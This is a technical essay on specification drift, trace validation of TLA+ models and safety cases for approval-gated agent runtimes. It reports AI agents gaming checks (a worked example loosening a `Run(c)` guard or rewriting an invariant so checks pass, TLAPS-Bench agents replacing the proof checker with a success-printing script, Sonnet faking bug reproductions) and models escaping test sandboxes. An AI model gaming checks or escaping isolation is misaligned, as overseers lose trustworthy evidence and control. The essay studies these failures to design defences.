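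Yang and colleagues report a much larger number, 1,270 unimplemented clauses across the ten official SDKs, with an average false positive rate of 14%. Most MCP clauses are optional or conditional, so many of these omissions are legitimate. For example, a server should notify clients when its list of tools changes. The TypeScript SDK sent this notification, but the Python SDK did not. Neither SDK violated a MUST requirement, but a runtime that waits for the notification before rechecking its permissions would work with the TypeScript SDK and fail with the Python one.

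The June paper appears to have tested the same version of the Python SDK (1.26.0) as Sun and colleagues did. That version passes every applicable official check, has 13 confirmed gaps, and fails five of Zheng and colleagues' principles. The three results are compatible because each is based on a different set of rules. Anyone who cites "MCP conformance" as evidence would need to say which rules and which edition they mean.

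### Agent2Agent between versions

A2A also has more than one version in use. *A2ABreak* (2026) explains that version 1.0 has one official data model but three ways of sending messages, and an SDK could implement any of them incorrectly. The Agentic AI Foundation counts six SDKs and describes a compatibility mode for version 0.3. In April 2026, the A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* described an official test suite for version 0.3.0. The June paper also tested a 0.3 SDK, so its results may not apply to version 1.0.

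Published descriptions of agents also lag behind the protocol. A2A clients find an agent through its "agent card", a file at a fixed web address. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, found cards from 65 providers, 15 of them at an address that A2A stopped using in version 0.3, where a client that follows version 1.0 will not look.

Lane also reports that only 10 of the 65 cards pass every structural check for version 1.0. That figure is doubtful because the checks treat a field named `supportedInterfaces` as an error, and version 1.0 appears to have introduced that name. If so, some of the cards Lane marked as wrong are more up to date than the checks.

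## SysMoBench: specifications written and checked by language models

Most of the checks described so far need people to keep updating the specification. Cedar's team keeps up with this work, but OpenClaw's maintainers soon dropped their conformance job. If a language model could revise the specification after every code change, far more projects could maintain one.

AI agents also cause drift. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) studies programmers who have agents write code from specifications in ordinary language. The programmers reported that agents depart from the specification while implementing it, and that later code changes leave it out of date.

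### Eleven systems and four phases

A language model must be able to describe existing code accurately before it can maintain a specification. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on eleven systems of 175 to 5,360 lines of code. Four are small parts of the Asterinas operating system, such as a spinlock, which makes a thread wait in a loop until a lock is free. Four others are distributed protocols, including Raft in etcd and leader election in ZooKeeper. The PGo compiler generated the remaining three.

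For each system, the model receives the source code and a list of the actions it must include and the details it should leave out. People have therefore already made some of the hardest decisions. The benchmark then scores the TLA+ specification in four phases:

1. **Syntax.** A parser checks whether the specification is valid TLA+.
2. **Execution.** TLC explores the specification, and the benchmark counts the actions that run without an error.
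3. **Conformance.** The benchmark compares the specification with traces from the real system.
4. **Invariants.** TLC checks properties that experts chose, such as "at most one thread holds the lock".

Each model uses its own names for variables and actions, so a second language model matches them to the names in the traces and the properties. Cheng and colleagues inspected these matches and found them correct. They also took two specifications known to be correct, renamed and restructured them in ten ways, and found that they received full marks. This shows that the matching tolerates new names, but it doesn't show whether a wrong specification would fail.

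### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 paper, all four models scored at least 80% for conformance on the spinlock. On etcd's Raft code, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached the conformance phase. It scored 8% when it wrote the specification directly and 15% when an agent translated the code statement by statement.

In May 2026 the benchmark's developers published results through SIGOPS, an association of operating systems researchers. Leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. These averages can't be compared directly with the scores for etcd, because they cover all eleven systems and the developers had changed the conformance test. Specula, the tool that repairs specifications until a program's logs pass, scored 100% on conformance and invariants.

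The newer test splits each trace into windows, each containing the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. TLC checks each window separately, which is similar to the method Maric used for the Internet Computer.

Many of the errors occur because the language models describe the textbook protocol instead of the program. When a ZooKeeper server receives a new vote from another server, it overwrites that server's old vote. Claude Sonnet's specification kept both votes, so it allowed states that ZooKeeper never reaches. A specification of an agent runtime could contain the same error if it keeps both decisions when a reviewer approves a call and then rejects it.

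The windows cover only operations that appear in the traces. In one run, the traces never exercised one of the lock operations, so the benchmark could not check it. Where the logged state lacks detail, the developers relax the check by hand and say they have no systematic policy for doing so. In *SysMoBench* (2026), a review of the 2025 paper of the same name, Demirbas asks whether the conformance score penalises good abstraction. A specification that copies the code line by line matches a log more easily than one that leaves out irrelevant steps.

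### One model, 19 out of 19 and 6 out of 28

In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, Dubray (2026) used SysMoBench to test whether models write better specifications in JavaScript than in TLA+, which is far less common in their training data. The JavaScript had to follow SAM, a programming pattern Dubray designed, in which an action proposes a change and separate code accepts or rejects it. Dubray tested four Anthropic models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

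Dubray recorded 28 windows from the Asterinas spinlock with two threads. Each state shows only whether a thread holds the lock and, if so, which one. In six windows, a thread tries to take a lock that is already held, so the state doesn't change. A specification in which the state never changes would therefore score 6 out of 28.

Haiku's JavaScript specification got that score. It rejected every proposed change, so it never left its initial state. It still passed the other three phases because the lock was never taken and so could never have two holders.

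Haiku also wrote a TLA+ specification of the spinlock. Dubray ran it through SysMoBench's usual procedure, in which a coding agent records new traces, cuts them into windows and writes the checking modules for TLC. The specification scored 19 out of 19.

In Haiku's TLA+, `AcquireLock` means that a thread starts trying to get the lock, so the lock's owner doesn't change. The agent read the specification and chose the log events that matched this meaning.

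| | JavaScript specification | TLA+ specification |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 of 28 | 19 of 19 |
| Who chose the windows | Dubray, in advance | The agent, after reading the specification |
| What `AcquireLock` means | A thread tries to take the lock, and gets it if it is free | A thread starts trying to take the lock |
| Failed attempts on a held lock | Included | Left out |

The two scores come from different specifications in different languages, tested on different windows, so they don't show that the agent raised the score from 6 to 19 or that Haiku is better at TLA+ than at JavaScript. Measuring how much the agent's choices matter would require running both procedures on the same specification. Under the fixed meaning, Haiku's TLA+ would probably have failed every window in which a thread obtains the lock, because its `AcquireLock` leaves the owner unchanged.

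The result shows that a specification can get a perfect score merely by agreeing with the log under its own interpretation of its action names. Dubray considers neither score wrong, since they measure different things. But checking whether two threads can hold the lock at once requires the windows in which a thread obtains it.

### A fixed mapping also involves choices

Dubray then fixed the variables and action names in advance for both languages. Each model wrote five specifications in each of three formats, with and without a short explanation of what every action does. The table gives the average share of the 28 windows that passed.

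| Format | Explanation | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript with SAM | No | 81% | 58% | 50% | 29% |
| JavaScript with SAM | Yes | 89% | 96% | 100% | 41% |
| Plain JavaScript function | No | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain JavaScript function | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TLA+ | No | 79% | 100% | 79% | 87% |
| TLA+ | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

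Haiku did poorly mainly because of the SAM format. It made no mistakes when it only had to write a function from the current state to the next.

The TLA+ specifications that fell short contained no wrong states either. They allow `AcquireLock` only when the lock is free, which is normal in TLA+, where a failed attempt can be a stuttering step. Dubray's test required every logged action to produce a next state, so windows that logged an attempt to take a held lock counted as failures.

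Fable's first SAM specification had a similar problem and failed all 11 windows in which a thread releases the lock. The specification kept each thread's status in a variable that the windows don't contain. The test set the lock's owner but not this variable, which then blocked the release. The lock does release when the specification runs from its initial state, although Dubray describes it as a lock that never releases.

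A fixed mapping can therefore reject a reasonable specification, but this does less harm than a flexible mapping accepting a poor one, because somebody will look into the rejection.

Etcd's Raft code was much harder, even with plain functions. None of the 20 specifications passed all the phases at first. Dubray then gave each model a list of its errors and let it rewrite the specification once, after which six passed. Three of Sonnet's five rewrites matched only 47–59 of the 97 windows, down from 93–95 before the rewrite. Sonnet had corrected the listed errors but broken parts that had worked. A maintenance tool that rechecked only the reported errors would have accepted these rewrites.

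### How to make a mismatch disappear

Take again the runtime that crashes and executes an approved call twice. Its log reads request, approve, run, run, and fails against the approval specification. An agent with the task of making the check pass could repair the runtime. It could also replace the guard `c \in approved` with two lines:

```
Run(c) == /\ \/ c \in approved
             \/ runs[c] > 0        \* retry after a restart
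          /\ approved' = approved \ {c}
          /\ runs' = [runs EXCEPT ![c] = @ + 1]
          /\ UNCHANGED <<pending, grants>>
```

The log now passes, and the comment makes the change look like sensible handling of retries. But the change allows any call that has run once to be repeated without limit.

Trace validation can't object to such a change. It asks only whether S, the behaviours the specification allows, overlaps with T, those that fit the log. Loosening the specification enlarges S to a set S′, so every log that passed before still passes:

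if S ⊆ S′ and S ∩ T ≠ ∅, then S′ ∩ T ≠ ∅

Model checking, by contrast, requires every behaviour in S to satisfy the property, so adding behaviours to S can make the check fail. TLC rejects the loosened `Run(c)` because one approval can now lead to two runs. The same kind of check caught Specula's bad repair of the Kudu specification.

An agent that can edit the property can get around this too. It might replace `runs[c] <= grants[c]` with

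`grants[c] = 0 => runs[c] = 0`

This requires that no call run without an approval. It sounds like the original rule, and the loosened specification satisfies it. Both checks now pass, even though a single approval can lead to any number of payments.

The agent could also change only the state mapping, leaving the specification and the property alone. If the logging code records the second execution as a "retry" that changes none of the four variables, the log contains only one run. Whoever controls the mapping decides what counts as a run and can therefore make almost any specification agree with the program. An agent that writes its own mapping has a reason to look for false passes, whereas thin logs cause them by accident.

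Agents propose changes like these. The newsletter Computer Things describes an agent that often responded to race conditions (errors that depend on the order of events) by suggesting that the specification permit them. Models also exploit specifications that are already too weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned rewards for programs that a verifier accepted. In one task, the specification exposed a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it.

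### Safeguards

The obvious defence is to stop the agent from editing whatever decides its score. TLAPS-Bench, in which agents write proofs about TLA+ specifications, does this strictly. Cheng and colleagues keep the model and the target properties in read-only files, and a program rejects new assumptions in the part that agents may edit. They built these protections around three kinds of cheating that they had seen in real runs:

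- One agent added the assumption that a false statement is true, from which anything follows.
- Another based its proof on a lemma that it had never proved. The benchmark now traces every lemma that a proof depends on.
- A third replaced the proof checker with a script that printed "All 214 obligations proved". Final grading therefore takes place in a fresh environment with the original tools.

This design suits TLAPS-Bench because proving a property never requires changing the model. But when the runtime changes, someone has to change the specification, so a team maintaining it can freeze only the properties, the log format and the state mapping, and even these sometimes need to change.

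A frozen specification can also be wrong. Cheng's team found 46 errors in specifications while preparing the benchmark. For example, MongoDB's specification let one transaction use two routers with different read timestamps. Earlier model checking had missed this error because it used only one router.

Dubray's fixed event format stops an agent from choosing a convenient meaning for each action. Dubray also made the check stricter, so that it accepts a window only if the specification leads to the recorded state and no other. To test this rule, Dubray wrote a deliberately loose specification in which any thread could become the owner when one thread took the lock. It passed all 28 windows when the recorded state only had to be possible, but just 11 under the strict rule. The strict rule suits the spinlock because each recorded action has one correct result. A runtime in which an automatic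 reviewer may allow a call, deny it or ask a person would need a weaker rule.

A team can also hold back some evidence to test a revised specification. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026) repair specifications written in ordinary language by asking questions about a program's behaviour. A language model answers from the specification alone, and they compare its answers with the code. They use new questions for each revision but measure progress on a fixed set kept out of the revisions. On one application, agreement on the fixed set rose from 59% to 89%. For an agent runtime, a team could hold back some traces and add several that the specification should reject. The loosened `Run(c)` would wrongly accept a call that runs twice on one approval, so a trace of that call would expose the error.

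Developers can also discourage empty specifications during training. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward to a specification that is trivially true, or to a model that changes the program it is meant to specify. These rules would not catch the replacement property above, which is neither trivial nor empty.

The remaining check is human review. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* recommends showing reviewers each change to the acceptance criteria as a diff. A reviewer who knows that each approval can be used only once would probably notice the two new lines in `Run(c)`, but might miss them if the same change rewrote a hundred other lines. Changes to guards, properties and mappings therefore deserve a separate review.

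### What Specula found in 48 systems

Despite these problems, AI-written specifications have found many real bugs. Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, and 207 of them were new. When Cheng and colleagues described the tool in July 2026, they had reported 89 bugs to the systems' developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24.

Specula reads the code, its documentation and its history. It writes the model and the invariants, and adds the logging itself. When TLC finds a violation in the repaired model, Specula tries to reproduce it in the real program.

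This last step matters because an inaccurate specification can't pass it as easily as it can match a log. About half of the suspected bugs that reached it were errors in the model or the invariants, and Specula used them to make corrections. The newest version reported 136 bugs in 14 systems and reproduced all of them in the code. Two had no visible effect because other parts of the system compensated.

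One bug was a deadlock in the parallel programming library that comes with GCC, a widely used compiler. A thread could go back to sleep while work was still waiting, because one of two ways of waking it failed to mark the work as pending. The bug had been there for at least five years. Specula found it and a second bug in about six hours of computing, and people needed another hour and a half to confirm both.

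Checking a system took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57, with a range of $19 to $168. Each part of MongoDB took a little over two and a half hours and cost $48 on average. MongoDB's engineers had spent ten weeks on their own attempt, though the two jobs weren't identical.

The procedure accounts for much of this success. On five systems, Specula with Claude Opus 4.8 found 62 bugs. The same model found two alone and three with the standard TLA+ tools, and it also reported a few false positives. The model matters too, since Specula found only ten of the 62 with Sonnet 4.6 and none with Haiku 4.5.

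Sonnet also cheated in six of the 39 cases where it tried to reproduce a bug that wasn't real. It faked the reproduction by putting an illegal state directly into the running program, which the instructions prohibited. Opus never did this. TLAPS-Bench's read-only files and fresh grading environment protect against cheating better than instructions do, because they work even when the model ignores the instructions.

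A smaller project found a bug in etcd's client library in a similar way. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) describes how a language model wrote an invariant, TLC produced a counterexample, and the language model explained the cause and suggested a workaround.

### Rewriting instead of maintaining

These results are about writing specifications, which isn't quite the same as keeping one current through years of changes. But at $57 per specification, a team might not need to maintain one at all. CCF's developers could have a new specification written for each release. Having one written for each of the 16 changes in a typical week would cost about $900.

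Such a model reproduces the code's mistakes, so the invariants have to express what the developers intended. Specula infers most of these invariants from the code as well. For example, MongoDB can report a write as committed once a majority of servers hold it in memory, before it is on disk. Specula concluded from the project's history that the developers intended this, and adopted a weaker invariant.

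That was the right decision for MongoDB, but the same reasoning could cause a serious error in an agent runtime. If a developer let each approval be used twice so that retries would succeed, an agent might find the change in the project's history and treat it as the new rule. A team can let an agent rewrite the model freely, as long as a person must approve any change to `runs[c] <= grants[c]` or to the definition of a run.

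## A safety case that rests on an outdated specification

People who deploy an agent often have to persuade someone else, such as a customer, a regulator or their own managers, that it is safe enough, and they can do this with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists its four parts as objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which it is valid. The reader should assume that the system is unsafe until the arguments show otherwise. A checked specification can serve as evidence, but if the specification is out of date, the argument can fail without any visible sign.

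### A fragment for an agent that needs approvals

The following constructed example is a fragment of a safety case for an agent that can send payments and delete files. The fragment's top claim is that no consequential tool call runs without a live approval. A call is consequential if its tool is on the operator's list of dangerous tools. An approval is live if a person gave it, it has not expired, and no earlier run has used it.

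| Support | What it claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The specification implies the top claim | The inductive proof about approvals, and a TLC run |
| Conformance | The runtime's recorded runs stay within the specification | 10,000 logs that passed trace validation |
| Records | The logs and the state mapping are faithful to what happened | A review of the logging code, and tests with seeded faults |
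| Deployment | The deployment meets the specification's assumptions | A review of the tools, passwords, network rules and approvers |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as the rule that connects evidence to a claim. The rule here is that the top claim holds during a run if all four supports hold throughout that run. If any support fails, the other three are not enough to establish the claim.

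The proof alone does not show that an approval is "live". The approval specification has no clock, so it relies on the state mapping to leave out expired approvals.

### How each support can fail

Spec drift breaks conformance. Suppose an update makes the runtime start each tool before deleting its approval, so a crash between the two steps can cause a duplicate run. The 10,000 logs came from the old version, so they aren't evidence about the new one.

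**Records** fails when the state mapping is wrong. Suppose a new version extends an approval's expiry time whenever the agent retries a call. An approval that a person meant to last ten minutes could then last for weeks. The logs still pass, because the mapping compares only the stored expiry time with the clock.

Deployment fails when the specification's assumptions no longer hold. For example, the operator connects a new tool that can issue refunds, but nobody adds it to the list of consequential tools. The runtime handles every listed tool correctly but issues refunds without approval.

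**Proof** fails when the specification allows behavior that the claim forbids. The top claim requires a person's approval, but the approval specification would accept an agent that approves its own requests.

None of these failures changes the result of the proof or the model check, because both examine only the specification. If a team runs TLC every night, the report carries today's date. A reviewer may worry about the year-old network review and trust the new TLC result, although rerunning TLC adds no information about the current runtime. An outside reviewer can't repeat even that check for OpenClaw, because its models are no longer publicly available.

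### Adding up the chances of failure

If the top claim fails during a run, at least one support must have failed. The chance of failure is therefore no greater than the sum of the four separate chances:

P(top claim fails) ≤ P(Proof fails) + P(Conformance fails) + P(Records fails) + P(Deployment fails)

This holds even if the failures are related. When two supports fail together, the sum counts that case twice, so it can only overestimate the risk.

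Suppose a team puts the four chances at 0.01%, 0.03%, 1% and 2%, which add up to 3.04%. Making the proof perfect would remove its 0.01% and lower the total to 3.03%. Halving the 2% doubt about the deployment would lower the total to 2.04%, so the team should spend its next week on the deployment.

The numbers for Records and Deployment are judgements. A wrong mapping can affect every run, so 1% means a 1% chance that the mapping is wrong, not that 1% of runs will fail. The bound is still useful because the team has to put a number on each doubt to calculate it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes a similar point about Google DeepMind's argument that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to work secretly against its developers. Without a quantitative summary of the remaining risk, nobody knows how large it is.

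The 0.03% for Conformance no longer applies once the runtime changes. Until somebody checks the new version, that chance and the total are both unknown, however small the other three chances are.

### What 10,000 passing runs can support

The 0.03% comes from a standard calculation. Suppose each run has the same unknown chance p of breaking the specification, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all conform is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

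(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 10,000 runs all conform, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.03%. With a higher true rate, a sample that size would have no failures less than one time in twenty. At 0.03%, a service with a million runs a day could have 300 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 10,000 runs are too few to establish that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day takes three million conforming runs.

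A service that busy could collect three million runs in three days, as long as nobody changed the runtime in the meantime. Suppose it has R runs a day, checks all of them, and finds no failure for T days. The limit is 3/(RT) per run. Multiplying by R gives the limit per day:

3/T failures a day

The amount of traffic cancels out, so only the age of the version matters. After a week without failures, the limit is three failures a week. To support a claim of at most one failure a year, the same version would have to run for three years without failures.

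An agent runtime that changed as often as CCF would have a new version every ten and a half hours. If each change restarted the count, the limit would never fall below about seven failures a day. A team can run many more tests before each release, but simulated runs may not resemble real use.

The calculation also assumes that the check never accepts a bad run. If it wrongly accepts a fraction m of them, the limit rises to 3/(n(1 − m)). For a check that misses half the bad runs, the limit rises from 300 failures a day to 600. If a particular fault cannot appear in the logs, m is 1 for that fault, and no number of passing runs can limit how often it occurs.

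Finally, the sample has to resemble future runs, and a new AI model can make those runs different even if the runtime's code stays the same. Suppose the runtime has a fault that lets one approval release two copies of a call if the agent requests both at the same moment. The old model requests both at once in one run in 100,000, which causes ten failures a day at a million runs a day. A sample of 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. The new model sends calls in parallel to save time, and it requests both at once in one run in 100. This causes 10,000 failures a day, with the same code, specification and proof. The operator may not know the model has changed, because outside suppliers can update their models without notice, as Lee and colleagues point out.

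### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied three systems with much stronger proofs than most specifications have. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are research systems whose developers proved properties of the code itself. Fonseca's team spent more than eight months looking for errors in how the systems implemented their distributed protocols and found none. But they found 16 bugs elsewhere:

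| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface to the network, disk and system libraries | 11 | Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers used one that can deliver a message twice, so an old update could overwrite a newer one |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two of the bugs could make incorrect programs pass |
| Specifications and test assertions | 2 | An assertion in a Chapar client was always true |

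In the fragment's terms, the interface bugs are mostly failures of Deployment, because the proofs relied on false assumptions about the surroundings. In one of them, Verdi used line breaks to separate commands but did not handle line breaks inside a command's arguments, so a client could send one request that the server executed as several. This bug would be especially dangerous in an agent runtime, which could ask a person to approve one call and then run two.

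The IronFleet bug is a failure of Proof. IronFleet recognises repeated requests and executes them only once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this guarantee, and they added a comment to the code saying so. A future developer could still remove the protection by accident, and the program would pass verification.

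Three research prototypes are a small sample, and these bugs were mismatches from the start, not drift. Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang. In an approval system, a crash or hang would usually be safe because nothing runs. The proofs also worked as intended. In a comparison by Fonseca's team, mature systems without proofs had many protocol bugs, while the team found none in these three prototypes. The interfaces where the bugs occurred usually had only a few hundred lines of code, so reviewing them is manageable.

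### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a hot duct. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, investigated why nobody had prevented the fire.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod a year earlier. The inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls this work the best opportunity to find the danger. But BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The ministry's team later classified that hazard as "Tolerable".

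Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This is an argument from conforming runs, but the runs were not representative. BAE Systems' predecessor, British Aerospace, fitted permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, and flights without refuelling gave no information about the danger of an overflow. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the aircraft were also getting older and that the air force used them more heavily from the late 1990s.

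The Nimrod safety case was defective from the beginning, so it isn't an example of pure drift. Haddon-Cave also found a wider fault that is a closer parallel. Military safety cases for old aircraft described each aircraft "as designed" and left out wear and maintenance problems. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss knew the real condition of the Nimrods, but they had no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed. Similarly, a runtime's developers know when an approval check has moved, but they won't report it if they don't know that a safety case depends on it.

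Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when used properly. He agrees with two safety researchers that people should use them to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". Under this advice, the fragment's top claim could be that there are at most a stated number of unapproved calls a day. The evidence could support such a claim, and later measurements could contradict it.

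### Test environments that were not isolated

Two disclosures in July 2026 describe failures of Deployment at leading AI companies. Both concern tests of models' hacking skills that relied on a false assumption about isolation. The tests did not involve formal specifications or products in use.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the evaluation prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, Claude reached the internet and broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither company knew about the open connection until the review in late July.

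A random sample of 10,000 of those runs would have missed all six about 64% of the time. Testing whether the machines could reach the internet would have exposed the problem before any model ran, and Anthropic lists such a test among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Many other assumptions about a deployment are also easy to test directly, while the runs rarely reveal whether they hold.

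A direct test has limits too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape from an environment built to be isolated. A check of the settings would probably have found nothing wrong. A long record of runs without incident would not have been reassuring either, because a model that searches for a way out needs to succeed only once.

### When evidence should expire

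In UK military aviation, the operator has to keep a safety case valid while the aircraft is in service. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines a safety case as applying to a given use in a given environment. If either changes, the old case no longer covers the aircraft.

A dynamic safety case applies the same principle to software that changes every week. It links claims to current measurements, so a new result can prompt a review of an old conclusion. Lee and colleagues propose a version in which a tool adds each new test or monitoring result to a versioned safety case. A separate validator checks whether the safeguards still work, and a registry stores the approved versions so that auditors can trace changes. For automated vehicles, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) recommends safety indicators that engineers measure on the road.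 If an indicator crosses its limit, the engineers may have to revise the safety argument.

Waiting for a bad measurement can be too late for approvals, because the first sign might be a payment that nobody authorised. It is safer to specify in advance which changes make evidence expire. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends two kinds of rule. Re-evaluation triggers are events that require a new assessment, such as a model update or a wider deployment. Validity boundaries are the conditions outside which the case no longer holds, such as a particular model version. For the constructed fragment, the triggers could be:

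| Support | Its evidence expires when |
|---|---|
| Proof | The specification, the property or the wording of the top claim changes |
| Conformance | The runtime's code, one of its libraries or the AI model changes |
| Records | The logging code, the format of the approvals data or the state mapping changes |
| Deployment | Somebody adds a tool, a password, a network route or an approver |

These rules, applied strictly, would leave a fast-moving team without a valid safety case much of the time. A looser rule might exempt changes that don't touch the approval code, but somebody would have to decide which changes those are. Performance optimizations made ZooKeeper's specification out of date, and few people would have flagged them as a safety matter. A reasonable compromise is to rerun the automatic checks after every change and require human review only for changes to the mapping, the tools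 or the network. Evidence should also expire after a fixed time, in case a supplier changes something without telling anyone.

The rules work only if the safety case records what it depends on. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* warns that when assumptions are missing from a safety case, working out the effect of a change takes "a significant amount of detective work". In the fragment, one assumption is that the runtime deletes an approval before it starts the tool. A developer who saw this assumption next to the code would know that reversing the order affects the safety case.

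Expiry also needs a consequence, such as delaying the release, returning to the previous version, or switching off payments until the new version passes. Otherwise people will ignore the expiry dates, and the case will become what *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) calls "shelf-ware".

### How much of an agent's risk this covers

One objection is that conformance covers only a small part of what can go wrong with an agent. Even in a runtime that follows its specification perfectly, a person may approve a harmful payment, or the agent may do damage through a tool that nobody considered dangerous.

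The objection is correct, and a made-up example shows how much it matters. Suppose an agent requests 1,000 harmful calls a day and reviewers reject 95% of the calls they review, so 50 get through. If 0.03% of all calls skip review, less than one more harmful call gets through each day. Better conformance would then achieve almost nothing, and the team should work on helping its reviewers. But if an update causes 10% of calls to skip review, 145 harmful calls get through each day, although the reviewers are as careful as before.

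Conformance therefore matters mainly because other safeguards depend on it. Any argument that human review makes an agent safer assumes that the runtime waits for the reviewer's decision and then runs the call the reviewer saw.

The example also assumes that harmful calls skip the review no more often than harmless ones. An attacker who finds a sequence of events that avoids the review will use it every time. The average failure rate could stay at 0.03% while most of that attacker's calls go through unreviewed, so a low rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of safety against deliberate misuse.

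A detailed formal argument can also distract people from larger risks. Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases for giving minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. In a safety case for an agent, the fragment about approvals should probably take up only a few pages, leaving more space for how reviewers make decisions and what the agent can do without asking them.

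## Detecting drift in an agent runtime: a worked example

Suppose a team has proved that the approval specification is safe, and its runtime follows the specification. The runtime deletes each approval just before it starts the tool. Then a developer adds a retry feature because one payment provider is often slow to reply. If a call gets no answer within 30 seconds, the runtime sends it again. The retry code doesn't check `approved`, so it repeats the call even though the first attempt has already used the approval. If the provider made the first payment but replied late, the customer pays twice.

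The proof and the TLC run still pass. Whether a conformance check finds the fault depends on what the runtime logs.

### Three logs of one fault

Take first a log in which every entry gives both the action and the call. A user approves payment a once, and the runtime runs it twice:

| Event | `pending` | `approved` | `grants[a]` | `runs[a]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | {} | {} | 0 | 0 |
| `Request(a)` | {a} | {} | 0 | 0 |
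| `Approve(a)` | {} | {a} | 1 | 0 |
| `Run(a)` | {} | {} | 1 | 1 |
| `Run(a)` | no legal step | | | |

`Run(a)` requires a to be in `approved`, so TLC rejects the log at the fourth event.

Now suppose the log records only the actions, not the payments they apply to. The user has approved two payments, a and b, and the runtime runs a twice before running b. The log up to that point is `Request`, `Request`, `Approve`, `Approve`, `Run`, `Run`. It passes because TLC can assign one run to a and the other to b. TLC can match the payments to the events in eight ways (two orders each for the requests, the approvals and the runs), but all eight have each payment running once, which isn't what happened.

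Without the calls' names, the check does little more than compare totals, so each unused approval can hide one duplicate run. When b runs, the log contains three runs and only two approvals. TLC rejects the log at that run, even though the run was legitimate.

The developer might also leave retries out of the log. This is harmless for a resent message in the two-phase commit example of Cirstea and colleagues, but not for a second payment. A developer who thinks of the second payment as a resent request could easily omit it. The log then reads `Request(a)`, `Approve(a)`, `Run(a)` and passes, even with every name included. More searching wouldn't find the error, because the log describes a correct run. The evidence of the second payment is outside the runtime, for example in the provider's receipts, which show two payments for `a`.

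### What runtimes record today

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what programs do, and many agent runtimes use it. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes the record, or "span", that a runtime should write when it executes a tool. The conventions require only the type of operation. They recommend including the tool's name, and the call's identifier if one is available. Arguments and results are opt-in because they may contain sensitive information. A runtime can therefore follow the conventions and still produce the log in which a duplicate run of a looks like a run of b.

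OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for the conversation and the tools available to the agent, but none for an approval. The conventions are still in development, and some names have changed, such as `gen_ai.system`, which is now `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* advises existing logging libraries to keep producing their old version unless a user chooses the new one, so two services in one company may use different names. If a parser looks for an outdated name, the state mapping has drifted even though the runtime and the specification still agree.

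Vendors add their own approval events. Anthropic describes a `tool_decision` event for its coding agent, Claude Code. The event contains the tool's name, the decision, the decision's source and a counter that orders events within a session. Sources include `user_temporary` and `user_permanent`. A permanent approval presumably covers many later runs, which the approval specification forbids. A team could make the logs pass by counting every accepted call as a new approval, but `grants[c]` would then no longer count decisions a person made.

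The meaning of "approved" can also change between versions. In March 2026, a developer gave approvals by an automated reviewer their own label in the logs of OpenAI's coding agent Codex (gabec-openai, 2026, *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly*). Users' approvals keep the label `user`. Anyone who had treated the older logs as a record of human decisions would have to find out how many of the approvals came from software.

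AWS's *Set up OpenTelemetry for OpenAI Codex* describes how to collect metrics on Codex's tool calls and approvals. Such totals are useful for a dashboard, but like a log without names, they can hide a duplicate run.

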